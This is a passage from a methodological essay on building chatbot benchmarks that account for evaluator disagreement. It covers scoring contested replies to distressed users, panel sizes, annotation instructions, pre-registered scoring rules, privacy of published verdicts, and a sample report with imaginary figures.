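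A filter would therefore remove a larger share of the incomplete messages than of the medically uncertain cases. It would remove 30.0% of the cases about seeking more context and 25.8% of those about emergency referrals, but only 19.2% of those about expressing uncertainty. This weakens the benchmark's *content validity*, which *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes as how fully an evaluation covers the relevant aspects of what it is meant to measure. Real users often leave out important details, so a chatbot could do well on the filtered benchmark and still handle their messages badly.

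Researchers disagree about how much hard items help to distinguish systems. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) credits a small number of very difficult items with much of a benchmark's power to separate the strongest systems. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) found that very hard items, like very easy ones, tend to separate models poorly. Both can be right, because an item distinguishes systems when some succeed and others fail, which depends on the systems tested. Neither finding justifies including a contested item in an accuracy score, because no output can be scored as correct until someone defines what counts as correct for that item.

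Contested items can still test whether a model can tell when people are divided. A chatbot that can't may present one side's opinion as settled. Hendrycks and colleagues set aside about 1,000 Reddit stories on which voters had split roughly evenly, and checked whether models were less certain about these than about the clear ones. On a measure where 50% is chance, three models scored between 56% and 69%.

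### Saying whose verdicts they are

Evaluators can agree almost unanimously and still represent only some of the people who will use a system. Hendrycks and colleagues collected their data from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. They also asked ten people in India to judge each short everyday example in the test set, and the majority judgement matched the original label in 93.9% of cases. The researchers suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings rather than cultural differences. Either way, a high score on the original labels supports a claim about the judgements of the original group, and the Indian check is evidence of how far that claim extends to people in India.

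Takeshita and Rzepka built their own dataset partly because some norms differ between countries. They note that greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek is acceptable in many Western countries but inappropriate in Japan. In one of their items, someone sings the theme song of a children's cartoon at the end of a tearful graduation ceremony. The Japanese label is "unacceptable", but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered "acceptable". This supports the claim that GPT-4o misjudged what these annotators would think, but not that it would be wrong about a graduation in Canada.

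If 30% of British adults reject a reply, calling it "acceptable to British adults" is still too strong, even though the claim names the population. The builder also has to give the percentage who rejected it.

### Ranking systems only when the order is secure

The two chatbots that scored 95% on agreed items cannot be ranked on those scores. The second scores higher, 90% to 57%, if every contested reply fails, but the first scores higher, 97% to 95%, if every contested reply passes. The ranking of Systems X and Y also reversed when the scoring rule changed.

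Chatbots can sometimes be ranked even when their ranges overlap. Suppose a third chatbot gives exactly the same 40 contested replies as the first but passes on only 54 of the other 60 items. Its range is 54% to 94%, which overlaps with the first chatbot's range of 57% to 97%. But any rule that scores identical replies the same way puts the first chatbot three points ahead.

A builder could block any ranking by inventing a strange enough rule, so she should consider only rules that suit the system's purpose. For safety leaflets, she could defend requiring 90% or 95% acceptance, but not a bare majority. If Y wins under both rules, she can say Y is better for leaflets.

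*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that scoring two systems by the same procedure is not enough to make the comparison fair. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) found that models at the top of a multiple-choice test about Hinduism could fall almost to the bottom when they had to complete passages on the same subject. Each test treated all the models alike, but neither result supports a claim as broad as "knows most about Hinduism".

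In *Exposure is not manifestation*, Shin (2026) compared how well a small specialised model and a large general one detected unwanted behaviour, such as flattery, in 720 chatbot replies. The small model was better at recognising replies written under a prompt meant to cause the behaviour (0.804 against 0.718, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while the large model was better at recognising replies in which the behaviour actually appeared (0.811 against 0.690). When both had to answer in the same format, the small model lost its clear lead on the first task. Another language model decided whether the behaviour had appeared, so the large model's advantage on the second task may partly reflect agreement between similar judges. Shin's recommendation that researchers state what they scored, which evaluator they used and what form its answers took is still sensible.

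### What evaluators say and what is acceptable

Philosophical restrictionists object to using unreliable verdicts as evidence for something beyond the verdicts, such as what knowledge is. Many benchmarks have a more modest aim. If a company wants to know how users will react to a reply, a 70 to 30 split is the information it wants, not a fault in the evidence. *Beyond Screenshots* (2026), a benchmark about animations in app interfaces, keeps answers such as "I don't know", and its standard for a good model includes being uncertain where people are.

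Unstable verdicts are a problem even for this modest aim. Suppose evaluators reject a reply after reading a very warm one, but accept it when they read it on its own. Users will see only one reply, so the rejections reflect the order of the survey more than how users will react.

The restrictionist argument applies in full when a builder says that a reply is acceptable without qualification. If she means that most users accept it, she can say that, and a good survey is enough to support it. If she means that sending it is harmless or right, she needs more, such as data on what happened to users who received similar replies, or an argument for the standard the majority applied.

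Takeshita and Rzepka warn that their labels do not necessarily show which actions are morally right. They add that even if the agreement of a whole society could settle that question, three or four annotators are not a whole society.

Hendrycks and colleagues report that models can partly predict "widespread moral judgments", but they also call their ETHICS dataset a test of "knowledge of basic concepts of morality". The labels support the first claim. A model that matches them has the knowledge described in the second only if the common judgements are right, or if knowing morality just means knowing what most people think. Few people would insist on distinguishing common judgements from correct ones for items such as cheating a shop assistant, but the distinction matters more for items on which a large minority dissents.

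### Matching claims to evidence

In research on testing, *validity* concerns whether the evidence supports an interpretation of a score. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) treats validity as a question about particular claims, with stronger claims needing more evidence. The same verdicts on replies to grieving users can therefore support one claim but not another.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
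|---|---|
| "Our evaluators accepted 57 of the 60 agreed replies." | The verdicts and the rule for agreement |
| "British adults would accept most of these replies." | A representative sample of British adults |
| "British adults accept most of what this chatbot says to grieving users." | The above, plus replies to a representative range of such users' messages |
| "The chatbot's replies help grieving users." | Data on how users fared, with a suitable comparison group |

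Many benchmark builders do not supply this evidence. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned something contested, such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages also depend on the judgments of reviewers, who sometimes disagreed. When a second reviewer checked 46 of the papers, agreement beyond chance averaged 0.524.

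Bean and colleagues recommend that builders state what a benchmark covers and leaves out, describe the human raters, and avoid reducing subjective labels to a single value. They use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to show how a claim can be overstretched. They consider it a generally valid test of such problems, but think builders and readers need to be clearer when they extend a claim from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". Going from "57 of 60 agreed replies" to "safe for grieving users" overstretches a result in a similar way.

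Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, observe that researchers often move from a broad idea to a measuring instrument without first defining the idea precisely. If a builder puts "good boundaries" on a five-point scale without defining it, psychiatrists A and C have to supply their own definitions. Subramonian, Daumé III and colleagues (2023), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, distinguish disagreement about what a task is from disagreement about how well a benchmark measures it. More training with the same scale might help with the second kind. A and C's disagreement was of the first kind, so the builder has to choose between their definitions or report a score for each.

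Even a precise definition would not be enough to support the claim that replies help users. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) favours an older account of validity, in which test scores should correlate with measures of other things as theory predicts. Freiesleben writes about models' abilities, but a builder could apply the idea here by checking whether users feel less distressed after replies that psychiatrists accept than after replies they reject.

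### Whether one dissenter can veto a finding

Under a unanimity rule, restricting the claim to agreed items gives too much power to anyone who objects. If one evaluator rejects everything, all 57 accepted replies become contested and only the three rejected ones remain agreed. The score on agreed items falls from 95% to 0%, and the range widens to 0–97%.

Requiring unanimity also puts builders who collect more verdicts at a disadvantage. Suppose everybody would accept a reply on reflection, but each evaluator has a 2% chance of pressing the wrong button. Three evaluators will be unanimous 94% of the time, and 100 evaluators only 13% of the time. With a large panel, a threshold such as 90% agreement avoids this problem, provided the builder sets it before she sees the results. An item with one objector among 100 evaluators then still counts as accepted, while an item with 30 counts as contested.

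Benchmark builders should check for carelessness before discarding an extreme evaluator's verdicts. SessionIntentBench excluded some workers for apparent low engagement because they chose the same side almost regardless of the question. That is reasonable for workers who were clicking through quickly, but the same rule could exclude a principled evaluator such as psychiatrist C.

Even a large minority's objection to one reply does not invalidate the whole finding. Because of the 30 objectors, the builder cannot call that reply acceptable without qualification, and it widens the range by one percentage point. She can still report the 57 replies that nearly everyone accepted and the three that nearly everyone rejected.

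### Whether developers can act on a limited claim

Developers can't wait for evaluators to agree, because saying nothing to a grieving father is also a choice. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) offers a useful test. When the evidence leaves several credible possibilities, an assessor should ask whether the same action is justified under each.

Suppose a company will release the first chatbot only if at least half of its replies are acceptable. The chatbot qualifies whether its acceptable share is 57% or 97%, so the company doesn't have to resolve the disagreement. If the company requires 98%, the chatbot fails either way. If it requires 80%, the decision depends on the contested replies, and the company has to decide how much weight to give the objections. The required percentage should depend on how serious a bad reply would be and whether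 anyone could undo the harm.

For a single contested reply, the developer often has more than two options. If 30% of evaluators object to a reply because it asks the father about his partner, the developer can try a version that acknowledges his loss and leaves the question out. Nearly everyone may accept that version, but evaluators would have to judge it to confirm this.

Sometimes every version divides people, but the company must still choose one. It can announce that it sends the reply because 70% of users accept it and the rest can easily steer the conversation elsewhere. Critics can then argue that a newly bereaved person will not find this easy. If the company announced only that the reply was acceptable according to a benchmark, critics would not know what reason to challenge.

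## Designing a benchmark that expects disagreement

Suppose a benchmark builder plans to evaluate a chatbot's replies to users in distress, such as people who are grieving, panicking or thinking about suicide. She first writes the claim she hopes to publish, leaving the numbers blank: "On average, __% of British adults who have recently sought help for distress would accept this chatbot's first replies to messages like these. They were divided over __ of the 100 replies, and __ replies met our written safety criteria."

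This sentence limits her benchmark to first replies, so she can use single messages instead of whole conversations. It makes the benchmark about which replies people would accept, not whether the replies help them. It also says whose verdicts count. Subramonian and colleagues note that researchers who want a model to match humans often do not say which humans, or use vague descriptions such as "normally-abled adults whose first language is English".

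The builder chooses adults who have sought help, since they resemble the people who will read such replies. Experience of a subject can change how people read a text. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which community members labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. She also asks three psychiatrists to check the replies against the safety criteria, because they might notice a risk that the adults would miss.

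### Personal judgement or one standard

The adults and the psychiatrists need different instructions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive instructions, which ask evaluators for their own opinion, from prescriptive ones, which ask them to apply a written standard even if they disagree with it. Descriptive data work like a survey, while prescriptive data are useful to someone who wants a system to follow one policy consistently. Röttger and colleagues argue that builders should explicitly choose one approach, because data collected without that choice reflect neither people's opinions nor a single standard reliably.

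To test the difference, the researchers picked 200 Twitter posts that had split earlier annotators two to one. They then had 60 crowd workers in the UK each label all 200 as hateful or not.

| Instructions given to 20 people each | Average agreement between pairs | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
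| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Agreement of 73.9% is roughly what would result if three out of 20 people dissented on every post. With the detailed guidelines, agreement was as high as it would be if five posts in eight had one dissenter and the rest had none. The short definition made no visible difference, and people given it tended to disagree about the same posts as people who gave their own opinion. Asking a question that sounds objective is therefore not enough to make evaluators apply the same standard. This was a small experiment on one kind of text, but the detailed guidelines made a very large difference.

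The instructions also change what a dissenting verdict means. Suppose the builder asks 30 adults, "If you had sent this message, would you personally find this reply acceptable?" and six say no because they find it too cheerful. Unless those six misread something, they have answered correctly, and the builder should report that a fifth of the 30 objected.

Now suppose the builder asks the psychiatrists whether the reply meets criterion 4, which requires a crisis number whenever a user mentions suicidal thoughts. Two say it does and one says it doesn't. Either somebody has misapplied the criterion or the criterion is unclear, perhaps because the user mentioned suicidal thoughts from ten years ago. The builder should find out which and, if necessary, rewrite the criterion and have the psychiatrists judge the affected replies again. Reporting that a third of the psychiatrists objected to the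 reply would be misleading, because they were asked whether it met the criterion, not whether they found it acceptable.

Evaluators can still disagree about standards when the criteria are written down. Psychiatrists A and C, who disagreed about how explicitly a chatbot must state its limits, could both apply a rule that requires an explicit reminder. A would still think the rule too strict, and whoever wrote it would have decided the matter against A. Röttger and colleagues warn that this decision can ignore minority views if the people affected have no part in it. An advantage of written criteria is that anyone can read them and object.

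### How many evaluators

If a share m of a population would reject a reply, the chance that a random panel of n people includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

With a 20% minority, a panel of three includes a dissenter 49% of the time, and a panel of 14 does so about 95% of the time. But a panel large enough to find a dissenter is usually much too small to show how many there are. To estimate the dissenting share to within w either way, with 95% confidence, the builder needs roughly

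n = 1.96² × m × (1 − m) / w²

| Share who would reject the reply | Evaluators for a 95% chance of at least one dissenter | Evaluators to estimate the share within 10 points | Within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 35 | 139 |
| 20% | 14 | 62 | 246 |
| 30% | 9 | 81 | 323 |

If one person out of 14 rejects a reply, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of the population that would reject it runs from 0.2% to 34%. Exactly one rejection is about equally likely (15%) whether 1.3% or 20% of the population would object. The rejection may also be a mistake, since even a 2% chance of each person pressing the wrong button would give a panel of 14 at least one accidental rejection about a quarter of the time.

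These numbers apply to each group that the builder wants to report separately. If she expects about 20% of younger people and 20% of older people to reject a particular reply, she needs about 60 people from each group to estimate each share to within ten points. Röttger and colleagues similarly estimate that representing a population's views on one text takes dozens of annotators, if not hundreds. They mention a study that collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but only for 15 texts.

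Three psychiatrists are enough for the safety criteria because the builder wants them to catch breaches, not to estimate how psychiatrists in general feel. If each would spot a given breach 80% of the time, independently of the others, at least one will spot it 99% of the time. She therefore reviews every reply that any of them fails, which also gives her a chance to remove false alarms. The calculation is too optimistic for a subtle breach that all three are likely to miss.

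### More replies or more evaluators

The builder can collect 3,000 verdicts from the adults, either three on each of 1,000 replies or 30 on each of 100. To compare the two plans, she assumes that 60% of the replies are easier and that 95% of people would accept each of these, while 60% of people would accept each of the others. She also assumes that some people are more lenient than others, with a standard deviation of ten points in their personal acceptance rates.

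| | 1,000 replies, 3 verdicts each | 100 replies, 30 verdicts each |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of error for average acceptance, with 300 people giving 10 verdicts each | ±2.0 points | ±3.7 points |
| The same, with 30 people giving 100 verdicts each | ±3.9 points | ±5.1 points |
| Chance that a 20% minority on a reply goes unnoticed | 51% | 0.1% |

The 1,000 replies give a better estimate of average acceptance, but the 100 replies are far better for finding which replies divide people. Even with the 100, if the true dissenting share on a reply is 30%, the estimate is still uncertain by about 16 points either way. The margins also show why she should spread the work over many people.

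Counting verdicts leaves out some of the work. Somebody has to write or collect 1,000 distressing messages and check that they are realistic. The verdicts also apply only to this chatbot's replies, so testing another chatbot will require new ones.

Several recent studies have tried to find the best balance. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated human answers modelled on five real datasets, and the answers of two imaginary models. Model A reproduced the human pattern of answers exactly, and model B reproduced it with noise added. The researchers then looked for the smallest number of verdicts that a statistical test needed to show that A was better. The table gives the results for three datasets when 30% of B's pattern was noise.

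| Dataset | Scoring by majority label | Scoring against the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 verdicts, 1 per item | 1,000 verdicts, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES) | 1,000 verdicts, 1 per item | 500 verdicts, 80 per item |
| Offensiveness, judged in 21 countries | 2,500 verdicts, 2 per item | 1,000 verdicts, 140 per item |

Two of the researchers, Korn and Welty (2026), turned these findings into general advice in *Building better AI benchmarks*. They say that the usual three to five evaluators per item are often too few and that builders often need more than ten, but that about 1,000 verdicts in total can be enough. They recommend more items for builders who score by majority label and more evaluators per item for those who care about the range of opinion. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) studied ratings on a scale in *How Many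 Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* and found that even five to ten ratings per item were too few for many scores. With a fixed budget, as many as 100 per item could give more reproducible results.

The builder should not copy the smallest design, 80 verdicts per item and 500 in total, which covers only about six conversations. That was enough in the simulation because model B's answers were corrupted to the same degree on every item, so any few items would reveal the fault. A real chatbot might reply well to grief and badly to panic, and six conversations could easily miss the difference. When the researchers measured the width of confidence intervals instead of running significance tests, the same spread-based score had its narrowest intervals on these three datasets with only five to seven verdicts per item.

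Two studies of other tasks recommend fewer evaluators. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), people rated images to test explanations of what single units in a neural network respond to, and for most budgets the error was lowest with one or two raters per image. In *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), which simulated the labelling of objects in pictures, agreement rose steeply with the first few raters but little beyond about six to eight. When the raters belonged to two sizeable camps with different labelling conventions, agreement was noticeably lower, even with more raters. It is usually clearer whether an image fits a description than whether a reply to a grieving user is acceptable, which probably explains much of the difference.

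Most of these studies treat the verdicts on each item as if they came from new people. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) instead resampled real verdicts while keeping track of who gave them. This raised the number of verdicts needed to compare models by majority label from 500 to 2,500 on the toxicity comments, which people had judged in batches of 20. For one score based on the spread of verdicts in DICES, the total stayed at 1,000, but the best number per conversation rose from 40 to 100. When the simulated models were closer together, a majority-label comparison on DICES did not become significant even with 50,000 verdicts. The DICES samples all came from the same 350 conversations and 123 people, so the exact figures may not carry over to other data. Still, a builder who ignores repeat evaluators will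 probably overestimate the certainty of her results.

All four papers with advice on significance testing come from the same small group of researchers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, but they do support the builder's own calculation. She wants to know both the average and which replies divide people, so she chooses to collect 30 verdicts on each of 100 replies, from 300 people who judge ten replies each.

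### Finding out why people disagree

Each adult can answer "acceptable", "not acceptable", "both are reasonable" or "it depends". "Both" is for someone who understands the situation and still finds each verdict defensible, so more information is unlikely to settle the question for them. "It depends" is for someone who needs to know more, for example whether the user is alone, and who then writes the missing fact in a text box. If most people who choose "it depends" name the same fact, the builder can add it to the message in a later version and see whether the disagreement shrinks.

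Anyone who chooses either of these options must also say which of the first two answers they would give if they had to pick. The builder then gets a yes or no from everyone and can still see that some people found the choice nearly arbitrary.

Two weeks later, each person judges two of the ten replies again without seeing the earlier answers. This produces 600 repeat verdicts, six per reply. That is too few to show whether people waver about a particular reply, but pooling the repeats for all the divided replies can show whether the dissent mostly persists. The builder also includes one extra reply that openly insults the user. If anyone accepts it, she checks their other answers before deciding whether they were careless.

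Xu and Jurgens report that people's verdicts can change over a session because of fatigue, the order of items and a tendency to settle for an easy answer. This is another reason to ask each evaluator to judge only ten replies and to show them in random order. Some evaluators may also find the messages painful. Röttger and colleagues warned their annotators about offensive language and let them stop at any time. The builder should do the same and report how many people stopped and at which replies, because the people most upset by a reply may be the ones who didn't judge it.

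Evaluators' reasons help distinguish a misreading from a different standard. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually do not record which guideline they relied on, so nobody can later connect their verdicts to the guidelines. It proposes that they record the guideline for every item. The psychiatrists can do this by citing the criterion that a reply fails and marking the words that break it.

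The adults have no criteria to cite, but they can still be specific. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) required annotators who found an unstated premise in a tweet to write it out, along with everything else needed for the conclusion to follow. Other people could then check that no step was missing. This would be far too much work for 3,000 verdicts on chatbot replies, so the builder instead asks people to mark the words that mattered most and finish the sentence "I would accept (or not accept) this reply because...". She asks this about acceptances too, because otherwise evaluators would soon learn that accepting a reply saves time, and only the minority would have to justify its verdicts.

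### Fixing the scoring rule

Before collecting any verdicts, the builder writes down how she will score them and gives a dated copy to someone outside the project. Her main score is mean acceptance, and she uses answers to the follow-up question to decide how to count "both" and "it depends". She will call a reply broadly accepted if at most five of the 30 adults reject it, broadly rejected if at least 25 do, and divided otherwise.

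She can check beforehand how well this rule works. If 30% of the population would reject a reply, the rule will classify it as divided 92% of the time. If 10% would reject it, the rule will do so 7% of the time. A reply that 20% would reject is on the boundary, and the rule will classify it as divided 57% of the time. She should therefore not read much into a change from 33 divided replies to 30 in the next version of the chatbot.

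The plan also says when she will exclude an evaluator, what she will do about missing verdicts, and which groups she will compare. If she made these decisions afterwards, she could favour the chatbot without noticing. In the sample report below, for example, the same verdicts would give a score of 87 with majority labels, 80 with mean acceptance, and 62 if only broadly accepted replies passed. A company that saw all three scores before choosing a method might convince itself that majority labels were best.

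A benchmark designer can still explore the data later, as long as she says which analyses she planned and which she didn't. If she finds a mistake in the plan, she should report the score under both the original scoring rule and the corrected one.

Using the verdicts later to test a model judge will require a different rule. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) divides a benchmark's questions by how well people agreed on them. It compares models with the majority label where agreement is high and with the spread of human answers elsewhere. The builder could do the same with her broadly accepted, broadly rejected and divided replies. She would need to set the boundary between high and low agreement before testing any judge, since moving it could change which judge scores best.

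### Publishing the verdicts

The builder should publish every verdict, with a code that shows which ones came from the same person. Readers who disagree with her scoring rule can then apply their own. They can also check whether a few strict evaluators account for most of the rejections. Pandita, Welty and colleagues report that public benchmarks often omit these codes, without which nobody could repeat their analysis.

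Replacing names with codes does not by itself protect evaluators' privacy. Suppose the file lists each person's sex, one of six age bands, one of Britain's 11 regions, and whether they have been bereaved. That makes 264 possible combinations for 300 evaluators, so many would be the only person with their combination. A relative who knew that a woman had taken part might find her in the file and learn that she had sought help for distress. Her written reasons could reveal even more.

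The builder can reduce the risk of identifying evaluators by publishing broader categories, such as three age bands and no regions, and by withholding results for any combination of categories with fewer than ten people. Withholding a small group's results is not enough if readers can work them out by subtraction. If she reports that six of 30 people rejected a reply and that five of the 29 under 70 did, readers can tell that the one older person rejected it. She can publish written reasons as categories, such as "gave advice too early", and let researchers see the full text if they agree not to identify anyone. If there are only three psychiatrists, she should leave out their personal details.

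These precautions make small groups harder to study, and some of those groups may be the ones the chatbot serves worst. Recruiting more people from them is a better remedy because it would improve both privacy and the estimates. Evaluators should also know before they start what she will publish, because she cannot take back a public file.

### A sample report

The figures in this example are imaginary.

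> We tested a chatbot's first replies to 100 invented messages from users in distress. Our evaluators were 300 British adults who had sought help for distress in the past two years. We recruited them through an online panel, so people outside such panels could not take part. Each evaluator said whether they would personally find each of ten replies acceptable if they had sent the message, and every reply received 30 verdicts. On average, evaluators accepted 80% of the replies (95% confidence interval 75% to 85%). They broadly accepted 62 replies, broadly rejected five and were divided over 33. Two weeks later, evaluators gave the same verdict on the divided replies 83% of the time. The figure would have been below 60% if everyone had wavered, so much of the disagreement seems to be lasting. On their first attempt, 21% of answers about these replies were "both are reasonable" and 9% were "it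 depends", usually on whether the user was alone. The most common objection was that a reply gave advice before acknowledging what had happened. Three psychiatrists checked the replies against our published safety criteria and at first disagreed about 14. Nine disagreements came from misapplied criteria and five from an unclear rule about past suicidal thoughts, which we rewrote. In the end, 91 replies met the criteria. Evaluators had broadly accepted four of the nine that did not. We fixed the scoring rule before collecting verdicts and did not change it. Individual verdicts are public, with ages in three broad bands and no regions. Our results do not show whether the replies help users, how people in other countries would judge them, or how the chatbot behaves later in a conversation.
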